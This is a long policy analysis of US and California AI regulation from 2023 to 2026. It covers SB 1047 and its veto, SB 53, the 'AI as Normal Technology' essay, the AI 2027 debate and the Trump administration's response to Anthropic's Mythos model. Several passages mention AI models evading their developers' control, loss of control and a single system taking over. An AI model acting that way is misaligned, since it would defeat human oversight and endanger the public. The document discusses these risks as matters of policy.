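Wiener and other supporters had a simple answer on start-ups, because very few could spend $100 million on training one model, and the bill did not let officials remove the cost condition when they updated the compute threshold. They also had a good answer to Li about shutdowns. The final bill applied the shutdown duty only to copies that the developer controlled, so a professor running an open model on her own computers would have kept it.

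On liability, supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee that nobody would ever misuse a model. In a joint letter, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called the measures the bare minimum for effective regulation. Thezvi, a supporter, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it.

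These replies did not fully answer Li's point about modified models. Under the bill, a developer remained responsible for any version of its model that somebody else had modified cheaply. Bengio had already told the Senate that people could cheaply strip the safeguards from an open model. If a developer found that a new model could help make a biological weapon, taking reasonable care would therefore probably mean keeping the weights private.

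The bill would have left most open models alone while making it very hard to release the most dangerous ones. Wiener's supporters saw this as the bill's purpose. Li and Ng could call it a flaw only if they thought that such models would not be very dangerous, or that the benefits of openness were worth the danger. Their objection to the bill's burdens therefore relied on the argument that the dangers were speculative, which Li had avoided making.

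### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He began his case by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The same day, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had supported the bill, cited almost the same figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) as a reason the veto would weaken AI safety around the world.

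The governor then asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation needed to build a model or on the system's actual risks. According to The Hill, he wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. This resembles Ng's argument to the US Senate that computing power is a poor guide to how much harm a model can do. It is also an odd reason for having no law on large models, because if small models are dangerous too, the natural remedy is to add rules for them.

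Newsom also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or used sensitive data. He added that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, according to Digitpatrox's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*. Ng and LeCun had similarly argued that rules should depend on how a system is used. But a system that most customers use only for basic functions may still help another attack a power grid.

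Later in the message, Newsom departed from the sceptics. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and called for safety protocols and severe consequences for bad actors. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. He wanted a law informed by evidence about where AI's abilities were heading, which seems closer to NTIA's monitoring than to LeCun's dismissal of the danger.

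Newsom's veto message did not mention open models, although he had told a technology conference less than two weeks earlier that he was worried about the bill's chilling effect on open-source developers. A grader who read only the message would put that objection at the lowest level of uptake, even though Newsom's remark is good evidence that it influenced him.

By the same test, the claim that rules should target applications reached the fourth level, as a reason for the veto. Attribution is moderate because, although Ng and LeCun had made the argument loudly, IBM had made it to the US Senate in 2023 and the EU's first draft had taken that approach. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who cited Li's criticism in her statement. OpenAI was trying to build AGI and wanted federal rules instead of state ones, so its opposition did not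 come from doubts about AGI.

### The expert report and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Li, one of its leading opponents, would help the state develop a better approach. She led the work with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Bommasani, a joint lead author of the marginal-risk paper, was among the main writers.

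The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and was considerably more worried than LeCun had been. It wrote that evidence linking AI to weapons risks and to loss of control had grown since its draft in March. It also argued that good evidence includes prediction as well as past harm, because nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. That argument weakens the case for waiting until researchers have demonstrated a marginal risk. The group recommended transparency from developers, outside risk assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents.

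The group thought training compute was the most attractive available measure of cost for setting thresholds, but that lawmakers should usually combine it with other measures.

Wiener put many of these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All developers covered by the law must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state.

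The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It covers models that help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developers' control. Like SB 1047, it excludes dangers from information people could find elsewhere.

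| Objection to SB 1047 | Newsom's veto message, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is speculative (LeCun, Ng) | Rejected | Rejected; the law covers mass casualties and loss of control |
| Rules should cover applications, not models (Ng, LeCun) | Given as a reason | Not followed; duties fall on developers of models |
| Compute is a poor measure of danger (Ng) | Given as a reason | Same compute threshold, with a revenue test for the heaviest duties |
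| The bill would harm open models (Li, Ng, LeCun) | Not mentioned | Largely met; no shutdown duty and no ban on releasing risky models |
| The bill would burden start-ups (Andreessen Horowitz) | A general concern for innovation | Largely met through the revenue test |

In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for singling out large models without regard to how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which did much the same but dropped the shutdown duty, the compulsory audits and the rule against releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. If his written reasons had been decisive, he should have objected to SB 53 as well. The burden on developers, including the open-source developers he had mentioned in public, therefore probably mattered more to him than the message suggests.

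His position may also have changed for other reasons. The expert report made the change easier to defend, and he could point to new evidence of risk. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Congress had still not passed a comparable law. By then the Trump administration was promoting open models, so a state law that made them harder to release would have risked a conflict with the federal government.

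## The essay "AI as Normal Technology" and its use by governments

In April 2025, while California was working out what to pass in place of SB 1047, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had also worked on the marginal-risk paper, made a much broader argument in this essay. They predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy and argued that people could keep control of it without drastic government action.

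### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four processes that people often call AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as LLMs, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. The economy changes only as use spreads, so a sudden improvement in methods need not cause a sudden change in jobs or output.

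GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but Narayanan pointed out in a slide presentation, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that lawyers do not answer exam questions all day. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because each request has a right answer. Preparing a court filing is harder to score because it takes judgement and good lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating it would change the profession far more.

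Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory typically ran its machines from one central engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Firms could learn to do this only by experimenting. The economist Paul David, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. On this view, a firm that gives its staff a chatbot but changes nothing else will also gain little.

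The French AI commission had expected generative AI to bring benefits sooner because it is easier to deploy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered this kind of argument by saying that people need time to change how they work, even when a product can reach everyone on the day of its release. They cited an August 2024 survey that found 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

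Safety concerns slow adoption further. The two authors had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

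Another obstacle is that much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down, so an AI system has to learn it on the job. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people.

This evidence is strong for medicine and driving. It is weaker for work in which mistakes do little harm, and "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledged that copywriters and translators had already suffered substantial job losses. The prediction also depends partly on regulation. The essay listed the American regulator of medical devices and the EU's AI Act among the things that slow risky uses, so a government that repealed such rules because AI is "normal" would remove one reason to expect it to spread slowly.

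### Superintelligence

A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), called superintelligence "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor propose replacing the concept of intelligence with capability and power. Capability is roughly how well a system performs tasks, and power is how much it can change the world around it. People can improve a system's capability while limiting its power, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

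"AI as Normal Technology" also doubts that AI can far outperform people at most tasks. Computers beat people at chess because chess rewards large amounts of calculation. In medical research, the limit is often missing knowledge, and reasoning cannot replace trials on patients. The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

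Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. He objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting accuracy, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never claimed a biological limit. They argued that people have always become more capable by using tools, and that better AI will improve human forecasters too.

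That answer makes the prediction harder to test, because a human team could match an AI just by copying its forecasts and contribute nothing itself. The original prediction allowed the humans only "simple automated tools", and it can still be tested fairly if both sides keep to that condition.

The distinction between capability and power is useful, but keeping the two apart requires restraint. If a company's AI makes better purchasing decisions than its managers, the company will want to let the AI make those decisions. If its competitors already let AI make theirs, refusing may be expensive.

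### Resilience and non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means improving society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer this to non-proliferation, or keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands. They defended this preference at length in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also written for the Knight institute, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but thought cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary regulation.

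They judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it:

- restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm;
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- bypasses normal democratic procedures, for example through emergency powers.

They don't rule such measures out, but want a stronger justification for a measure the more of these features it has.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against non-proliferation by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, a material that is very hard to obtain. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are well known and downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and keep adding controls, and a single discovery that made training cheap could defeat them all.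 Bourgon had told the Senate that advanced chips were such a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, but a ban on selling chips does not restrict access to models that people can already download.

Resilience would mean paying experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic biology, and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. The best precedent in "AI as Normal Technology" is free software that searches for security flaws, which the marginal-risk paper also discusses. It has outperformed unaided people for years and is now used mainly for defence. The precedent is limited because a tool that finds a flaw still leaves much of the attack to a person, whereas an AI agent might carry out the rest.

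The account of diffusion in "AI as Normal Technology" creates a more serious difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but by their reasoning hospitals, schools and power companies will be slow to adopt new defences. They accept that the transition will not be smooth by default, that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time. Their position is therefore fairly close to that of people who want a short delay before release and a serious effort to strengthen defences during it.

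Resilience also requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they wrote that years of accumulated vetoes and procedures had made it hard for the American government to provide these. The Commerce Department's report on open weights had the same weakness.

People can favour resilience without believing that AI is a normal technology. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society is not ready to prevent them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she still rejected an all-out effort to prevent widespread access to the models. An official who funds defences may therefore have been persuaded by someone much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor.

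### What they do and do not predict

Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast of decades the median outcome and give no probabilities. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They think AI could eventually automate most intellectual tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones.

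Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", do not predict that models will stop improving. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people were disappointed with the model and became more interested in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor told them that this disappointment was a poor reason to agree with it, since they expected AI's effects to be slow even if models kept improving quickly. They also objected to being called AI sceptics, and they fit the label only because they reject AGI as a guide to policy.

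Their position has changed in some respects. In the 2025 guide they wrote that they had been wrong to dismiss the feeling of very rapid adoption as a cognitive bias. Earlier technologies reached people gradually, as prices fell, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and they have to decide whether to use it. They thought this had probably made diffusion slightly faster. They also wrote that resilience should cover diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They said their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI systems became able to improve themselves, but at the time they thought the field was nowhere close to this.

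*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems very like AGI to arrive gradually over the next few decades. They conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted one that challenged the belief that AI is an exception to everything known about technology.

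### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander's full response for the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the danger by controlling systems whose goals may be wrong. The two sides later found they agreed about more than this suggests. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

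The statement defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. *AI 2027* agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, spreading gradually as industries learned to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

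This concession is larger than it looks. In the subtitle of "AGI Is Not a Milestone", as listed in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor denied that any "capability threshold" would lead to sudden impacts, but strong AGI sounds very much like such a threshold. They reconcile the two positions by arguing that a system cannot reach strong AGI in a laboratory. It would have to learn by working in the world, and that would determine how fast it progressed.

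Everyone who signed thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The median estimates of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland were 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027* that April. All the signatories also thought that AI might achieve top scores on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

An official therefore cannot decide between the two views from a few years of events. Steady growth, ordinary employment figures and even perfect test scores in 2027 would be consistent with both. Kapoor and Larsen attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 that tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near term. *AI 2027* treats some tests of AI research as important evidence of how soon AI will automate the field, but Narayanan and Kapoor put much less weight on test scores. The two sides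 are working together on measures that would separate their forecasts sooner.

The signatories also all supported independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and keeping current AI from controlling critical systems autonomously. A government can adopt all of these policies without choosing between the two forecasts.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

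The comparison with electricity has one obvious weakness. A dynamo could not redesign the factory, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might.

Suppose an insurer wants AI to settle claims. Engineers have to connect a model to the company's old databases. Experienced staff know which claims deserve a second look, but nobody has written this down. Managers have to reorganise the department, and a regulator has to accept the result. An AI that learned as well as a good new employee could do the engineering, pick up the unwritten rules by working beside the staff for a few months, and draft the reorganisation. It could not make the regulator decide any faster, but the insurer might still finish in one year instead of ten.

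Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where the obstacle lies outside the AI, as with clinical trials, liability law and public consent. It is weaker where the obstacle is a shortage of skilled labour, as in much of product development and reorganisation.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI systems may have to learn separately in each industry, or even in each organisation, because firms are unwilling or not allowed to share their data. But a thousand insurers can train their systems at the same time, so separate learning raises the total cost more than it delays adoption. The length of the delay depends on how much practice a system needs to learn a job. The essay's forecast of decades is reasonable if systems need as much practice as self-driving cars did, but it is probably wrong for most office work if they need only as much as a new employee.

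AI companies are a special case because they can adopt their own models for research without persuading an outside customer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that using AI to improve AI would still run into external limits. But in the joint statement they agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. This is hard to reconcile with their principle that risks arise from deploying AI rather than developing it, unless a company's internal use counts as deployment. If it does, rules that begin when a product goes on sale will miss some of the danger, which was Bengio's objection to Ng's approach in 2023.

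### Evidence of official use

Narayanan presented the essay at a World Bank conference on development, the only official setting in which it is known to have appeared. In his slides, he advised governments to prioritise the spread of AI over innovation, and to invest in things that become more valuable as automation increases, such as worker training, open data and energy infrastructure. The slides also included the advice to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". He used radiology as an example of slow change. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but projections still showed the profession growing for decades.

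The talk is evidence that Narayanan had access to the Bank, but not that the Bank used the essay, because the slides are his own and not a Bank document. Kapoor's appearance on *Interpreting India*, a podcast from the think tank Carnegie, is even weaker evidence about governments. The search for official uses did not cover parliamentary evidence, national AI strategies, OECD and central-bank reports or Indian policy papers, so it is unknown whether any of them cites the essay.

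If governments use similar ideas without citing the essay, it will be hard to show that the ideas came from it. Officials had already seen AI compared to electricity before 2025, in Ng's statement to the Senate and in the French commission's report. Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their framework from an older theory of how innovations spread, and credit the influence of Jeffrey Ding, who had testified beside LeCun in September 2023. A strategy that stresses adoption could therefore reflect Ding's influence as much as theirs. Use of the phrase "normal technology" would be a better sign of the essay's influence.

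The authors reported little success in Washington. In May 2026 they wrote that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers, which both sides of the AGI debate supported. They mentioned a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks, but it contained only recommendations.

The essay did better with the press and business. Within a month, the *New York Times* ran three opinion pieces that discussed it in depth, one of them co-written by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The essay also reassured people in charge of AI strategy in various industries, who told its authors that they had already been thinking along the same lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The blogger oviliahelens writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that the essay is popular mainly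 because people would like it to be true.

Officials may well find it attractive for the same reasons, so a citation would be weak evidence that the essay caused a decision. They could also cite the title in support of a policy that the authors oppose. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, predicted that the label could become a catchphrase among policy specialists and that people would misinterpret it. The reviewer noted that the argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. "AI as Normal Technology" goes further, stating that governments "can and must regulate" new high-stakes uses that people find for AI.

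## The Trump White House, January 2025 to August 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor had little success in Washington, but two investors who also doubted that AGI was imminent worked in the White House. David Sacks, of the venture-capital firm Craft Ventures, was President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and a host of the technology podcast *All-In*. Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was senior policy adviser on AI. Trump announced Krishnan's appointment in December 2024, according to NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role*.

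These sceptics held office, so they did not need to persuade officials to listen. It is hard to tell whether their doubts about AGI caused the policies they supported, because both men had other reasons to want light regulation. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Craft Ventures moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when Sacks began advising the White House. That dealt with two conflicts of interest, but someone who has spent years backing start-ups may dislike regulation even without owning shares in them.

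### The race with China and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three days later he signed a new order that effectively ended the safety testing Biden had required, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The same month, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Fortune (2025) quoted the line that August in an article about Silicon Valley's retreat from the term. The administration therefore dropped the testing requirements while the industry was unusually confident about AGI, without waiting for evidence that AGI was far off.

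In July 2026, Krishnan told the legal podcast Law, disrupted that the administration's "whole worldview" was about how to win the AI race with China. Before he was sworn in, he entered the White House on a guest pass to brief officials about a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He faulted the Biden administration for having "purely focused on existential risks" and for making it hard for allies to get American technology. The first complaint is exaggerated, since Biden's order had also commissioned the NTIA report that recommended leaving open models unrestricted.

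Other officials attacked fears about AI safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to capture regulators. Andreessen Horowitz had made much the same charge to the House of Lords in 2023. The charge does not depend on any view about when AGI will arrive.

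Trump also asked for an AI Action Plan, which Sacks and Krishnan produced in July 2025. Fortune (2025) described an event for the plan where several hundred people stood and cheered Vance, who told them, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders."

Krishnan said the plan's approach was, in Sacks's phrase, to "let Silicon Valley cook". He also said that its 30 pages contained a lot about the risks of AI, and that it presented more technology and innovation as the best way to handle them. He was speaking a year later, after the government had begun asking for early access to powerful models, so he had a motive to stress how seriously the plan had taken risk.

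### Sacks against the "doomers"

On 9 August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted his argument in full and endorsed it in *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

Sacks said the doomers forecast a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. If that were happening, he reasoned, one company's lead would be growing. Instead the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics. He added that models could not set their own objectives and that people still had to prompt them heavily and check their work. He concluded that predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

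Sacks was right that the competition was close, but this was weak evidence against a take-off. The people who feared one expected it to begin when AI could do most AI research by itself. In August 2025 that was still about two years away according to *AI 2027*, so they had no reason to expect a runaway leader yet. Close competition also doesn't show how far the competitors are from AGI, since five companies can be level with one another whether they are two years away from it or thirty.

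Sacks had a better argument about power. Quoting the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, he suggested that many models of similar ability would create a balance of power between groups of people and their AIs, so no single AGI could dominate. This is a serious answer to the fear that one system or company will take over. It does not address misuse, which may become worse if more people have access to powerful models. The worst outcome Sacks himself described was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship and control.

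Sacks twice conceded that the situation could change, but in the post he did not propose any way for officials to notice if it did.

### How Washington took GPT-5

Sacks posted his argument shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. In the weeks after the release, Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". He said he would explain separately, but people who replied assumed GPT-5 was his evidence.

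The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-5* that the same view had spread quickly in Washington. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, said that people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. The *Financial Times* cited analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and was now focused on making sure American chips and models "rule the world". Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would now see preparing for transformative AI as less urgent.

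Mowshowitz argued that they had misunderstood what OpenAI had released. The name GPT-5 covered several models, including a fast one for ordinary users and slower ones that reasoned for longer, and people often judged all of them by the fast one. Altman said that OpenAI could have made another giant model but was short of chips, so it had tried to make a very useful one that was cheap to run. Kapoor, who tested GPT-5, found its performance middling but thought it stood out for cost and speed, which fits Altman's account.

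The comparison with GPT-4 was also misleading because OpenAI had released several better models in between, among them o1 and o3, so each step looked small even though the total change was large. The policy writer Dean Ball thought models had improved more in the year to April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI also had an unreleased reasoning model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. If OpenAI had waited a few months and called that model GPT-5, Krishnan would presumably have found it harder to say that anything had been proven wrong, although the technology would have been the same.

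GPT-5 did justify some revision of AGI forecasts. Altman's hints had encouraged hopes that it would be AGI, or nearly AGI, and anyone who expected that was wrong. But few forecasters had expected AGI as early as 2025. A disappointing model in August 2025 could make AGI in 2026 less likely without changing the odds for 2032 much, and a government deciding whether to build up its capacity to evaluate AI needs to know the odds for 2032 as well.

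### The revision of AI 2027

Sceptics later found what looked like better evidence when *AI 2027* moved its forecast back. Marcus announced the change as breaking news in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He pointed out that Vance had mentioned the scenario and reported that Krishnan was angry at having been misled. He argued that the United States had built its whole national policy, "such as it is", around the fantasy of imminent AGI.

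Marcus's claim is hard to reconcile with the public statements of Sacks and Krishnan, the president's two main advisers on AI, who had dismissed imminent AGI that summer, before the revision. Krishnan's "proven wrong" was a response to GPT-5, so the new forecast cannot have been the reason for it. The claim is more plausible if Marcus meant the national economy, where companies were spending enormous sums in the hope of reaching AGI.

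Marcus also complained that the White House took its cues from popular podcasts, including *All-In*, and that their hosts had refused to let him reply to *AI 2027*. Because he has no obvious reason to understate his own influence, his complaint is fairly good evidence that Marcus, the best-known academic sceptic in America, did not persuade the White House, even though two of its advisers had come to share part of his view.

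The revision did not show that AGI was distant. Marcus had spoken of 50 years in 2023, but by September 2025 he was saying 8 to 15 years, or 2033 to 2040. Two of the three median estimates that the *AI 2027* team gave in the November 2025 joint statement fell within that range. The most prominent sceptic and the most prominent alarmists still disagreed about a great deal, but all expected AGI soon enough that a government that began preparing in 2025 might not finish in time.

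Sacks was still warning about the opposite error in January 2026, when he said that America could lose the AI race through too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

### Claude Mythos and the change of policy

The administration changed course in the spring of 2026 because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The change did not require anyone in government to regard the model as AGI. According to Krishnan, Anthropic told the administration about the model a week or two before announcing it.

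Officials saw that American organisations could use the model to find their own weaknesses first, but worried about who else might get hold of such a tool. Krishnan recalled that Vance trusted companies like Microsoft and Apple to look after themselves but asked who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana. It was a good question, since a small water utility will be among the last to adopt new defences.

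Anthropic had given about 50 companies access to the model and wanted to expand this to 120. Platformer reported that the White House objected on security grounds and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power left for its government customers. Anthropic denied that it had a shortage. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to give the government early access to their new models. Krishnan helped to broker these deals, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to review the models. It had been the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the administration renamed it and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulations imposed "under the guise of national security".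 Less than a year later, the administration gave national security as its reason for having the same office examine models before release.

Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, took this as proof that the administration should have taken safety seriously from the start. The narrower lesson is Bengio's earlier point that an AI can be dangerous without being AGI. Sacks and Krishnan could have been right about AGI and still have left the government unprepared for Mythos. Krishnan said officials felt they had been "caught by surprise".

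### What Trump ordered in June

Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. By then Sacks had left his post as AI adviser for a role on the president's council of science advisers. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate inside the administration, in which one side was concerned about cyberattacks.

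The order that Trump signed on 2 June was narrower and voluntary. It works in stages:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency develop benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (Roll Call (2026) lists the agencies).
- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.
- If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect its secrets.
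- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the operators of critical infrastructure can find and repair weaknesses early.

Officials had until 1 August to design this framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though some news reports described it as a review before general release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer the government a single day and still take part.

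Trump's order also expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. Sacks had long opposed such controls. He quite likely influenced the order, since a broader draft was followed by reported phone calls, a delay and a narrower text, though reports of the calls cannot show which clauses they changed. Officials who had resisted regulation for months would probably have opposed mandatory licensing even without him.

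Even so, the administration had accepted in its own criteria that a model's abilities could justify government attention before anybody had built it into a product. Ng and the French government had disputed this in 2023. The order also relies on a capability test, as Altman had wanted, instead of a compute threshold.

### The halt to Claude Fable

Within two weeks of disclaiming any licensing regime, the government stopped the release of Claude Fable, a consumer version of Anthropic's new model with safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using its hacking abilities. The government used export controls to do this, according to commentators on a 16 June livestream.

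One of them, Shapira, wants governments to be able to pause AI development, and he welcomed the precedent in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*. But he thought the government had acted with bad motives and compared the process to a clown show. One of the hosts worried that such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful. They had some grounds for suspicion, because the administration was already in court defending an attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models.

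The halt therefore can't be read simply as a conversion to AI safety, but it does show a weakness in the policy that Sacks and Krishnan favoured. Under a licensing law, Anthropic would have known in advance what it had to prove, to whom and by when. Without one, the government still intervened when it was alarmed, but it used a power designed for another purpose, and Anthropic had less protection against an official with a grudge.

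The host of Law, disrupted asked Krishnan whether the government might block a model under the voluntary scheme. Krishnan called the question theoretical and moot because, in his experience, the companies and the government collaborated well. But a power to block matters only when they disagree, and the host had opened by mentioning the temporary block on Anthropic's new model and restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Krishnan disputed the host's account of a policy change but did not deny that the government had wanted time to secure critical systems.

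### Krishnan's departure

Krishnan announced on 6 June that he would leave at the end of the month. In his post, he called the job a privilege and said he would go on to work on "some of the large challenges facing America on AI" (Pulse 2.0, 2026). He also mentioned the Action Plan in his statement and thanked Sacks, whom he called a close collaborator (The American Bazaar, 2026). According to The Jerusalem Post, he gave no reason for leaving, so his exit is not evidence that he had lost an argument over Mythos.

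He said more about policy in an interview with the *Financial Times* on 3 July. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he said, referring to the agency that approves new medicines (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*). In 2023, Marcus and Bengio had both cited the testing of medicines as a model for AI. On the podcast later that month, Krishnan said that nobody wanted companies to wait months and hire teams of lawyers before a launch, but that the government also had to act when a model threatened national infrastructure. He saw no contradiction between these positions, and in principle there is none, but a government that rules out a regulator needs another way to decide which models are a threat.

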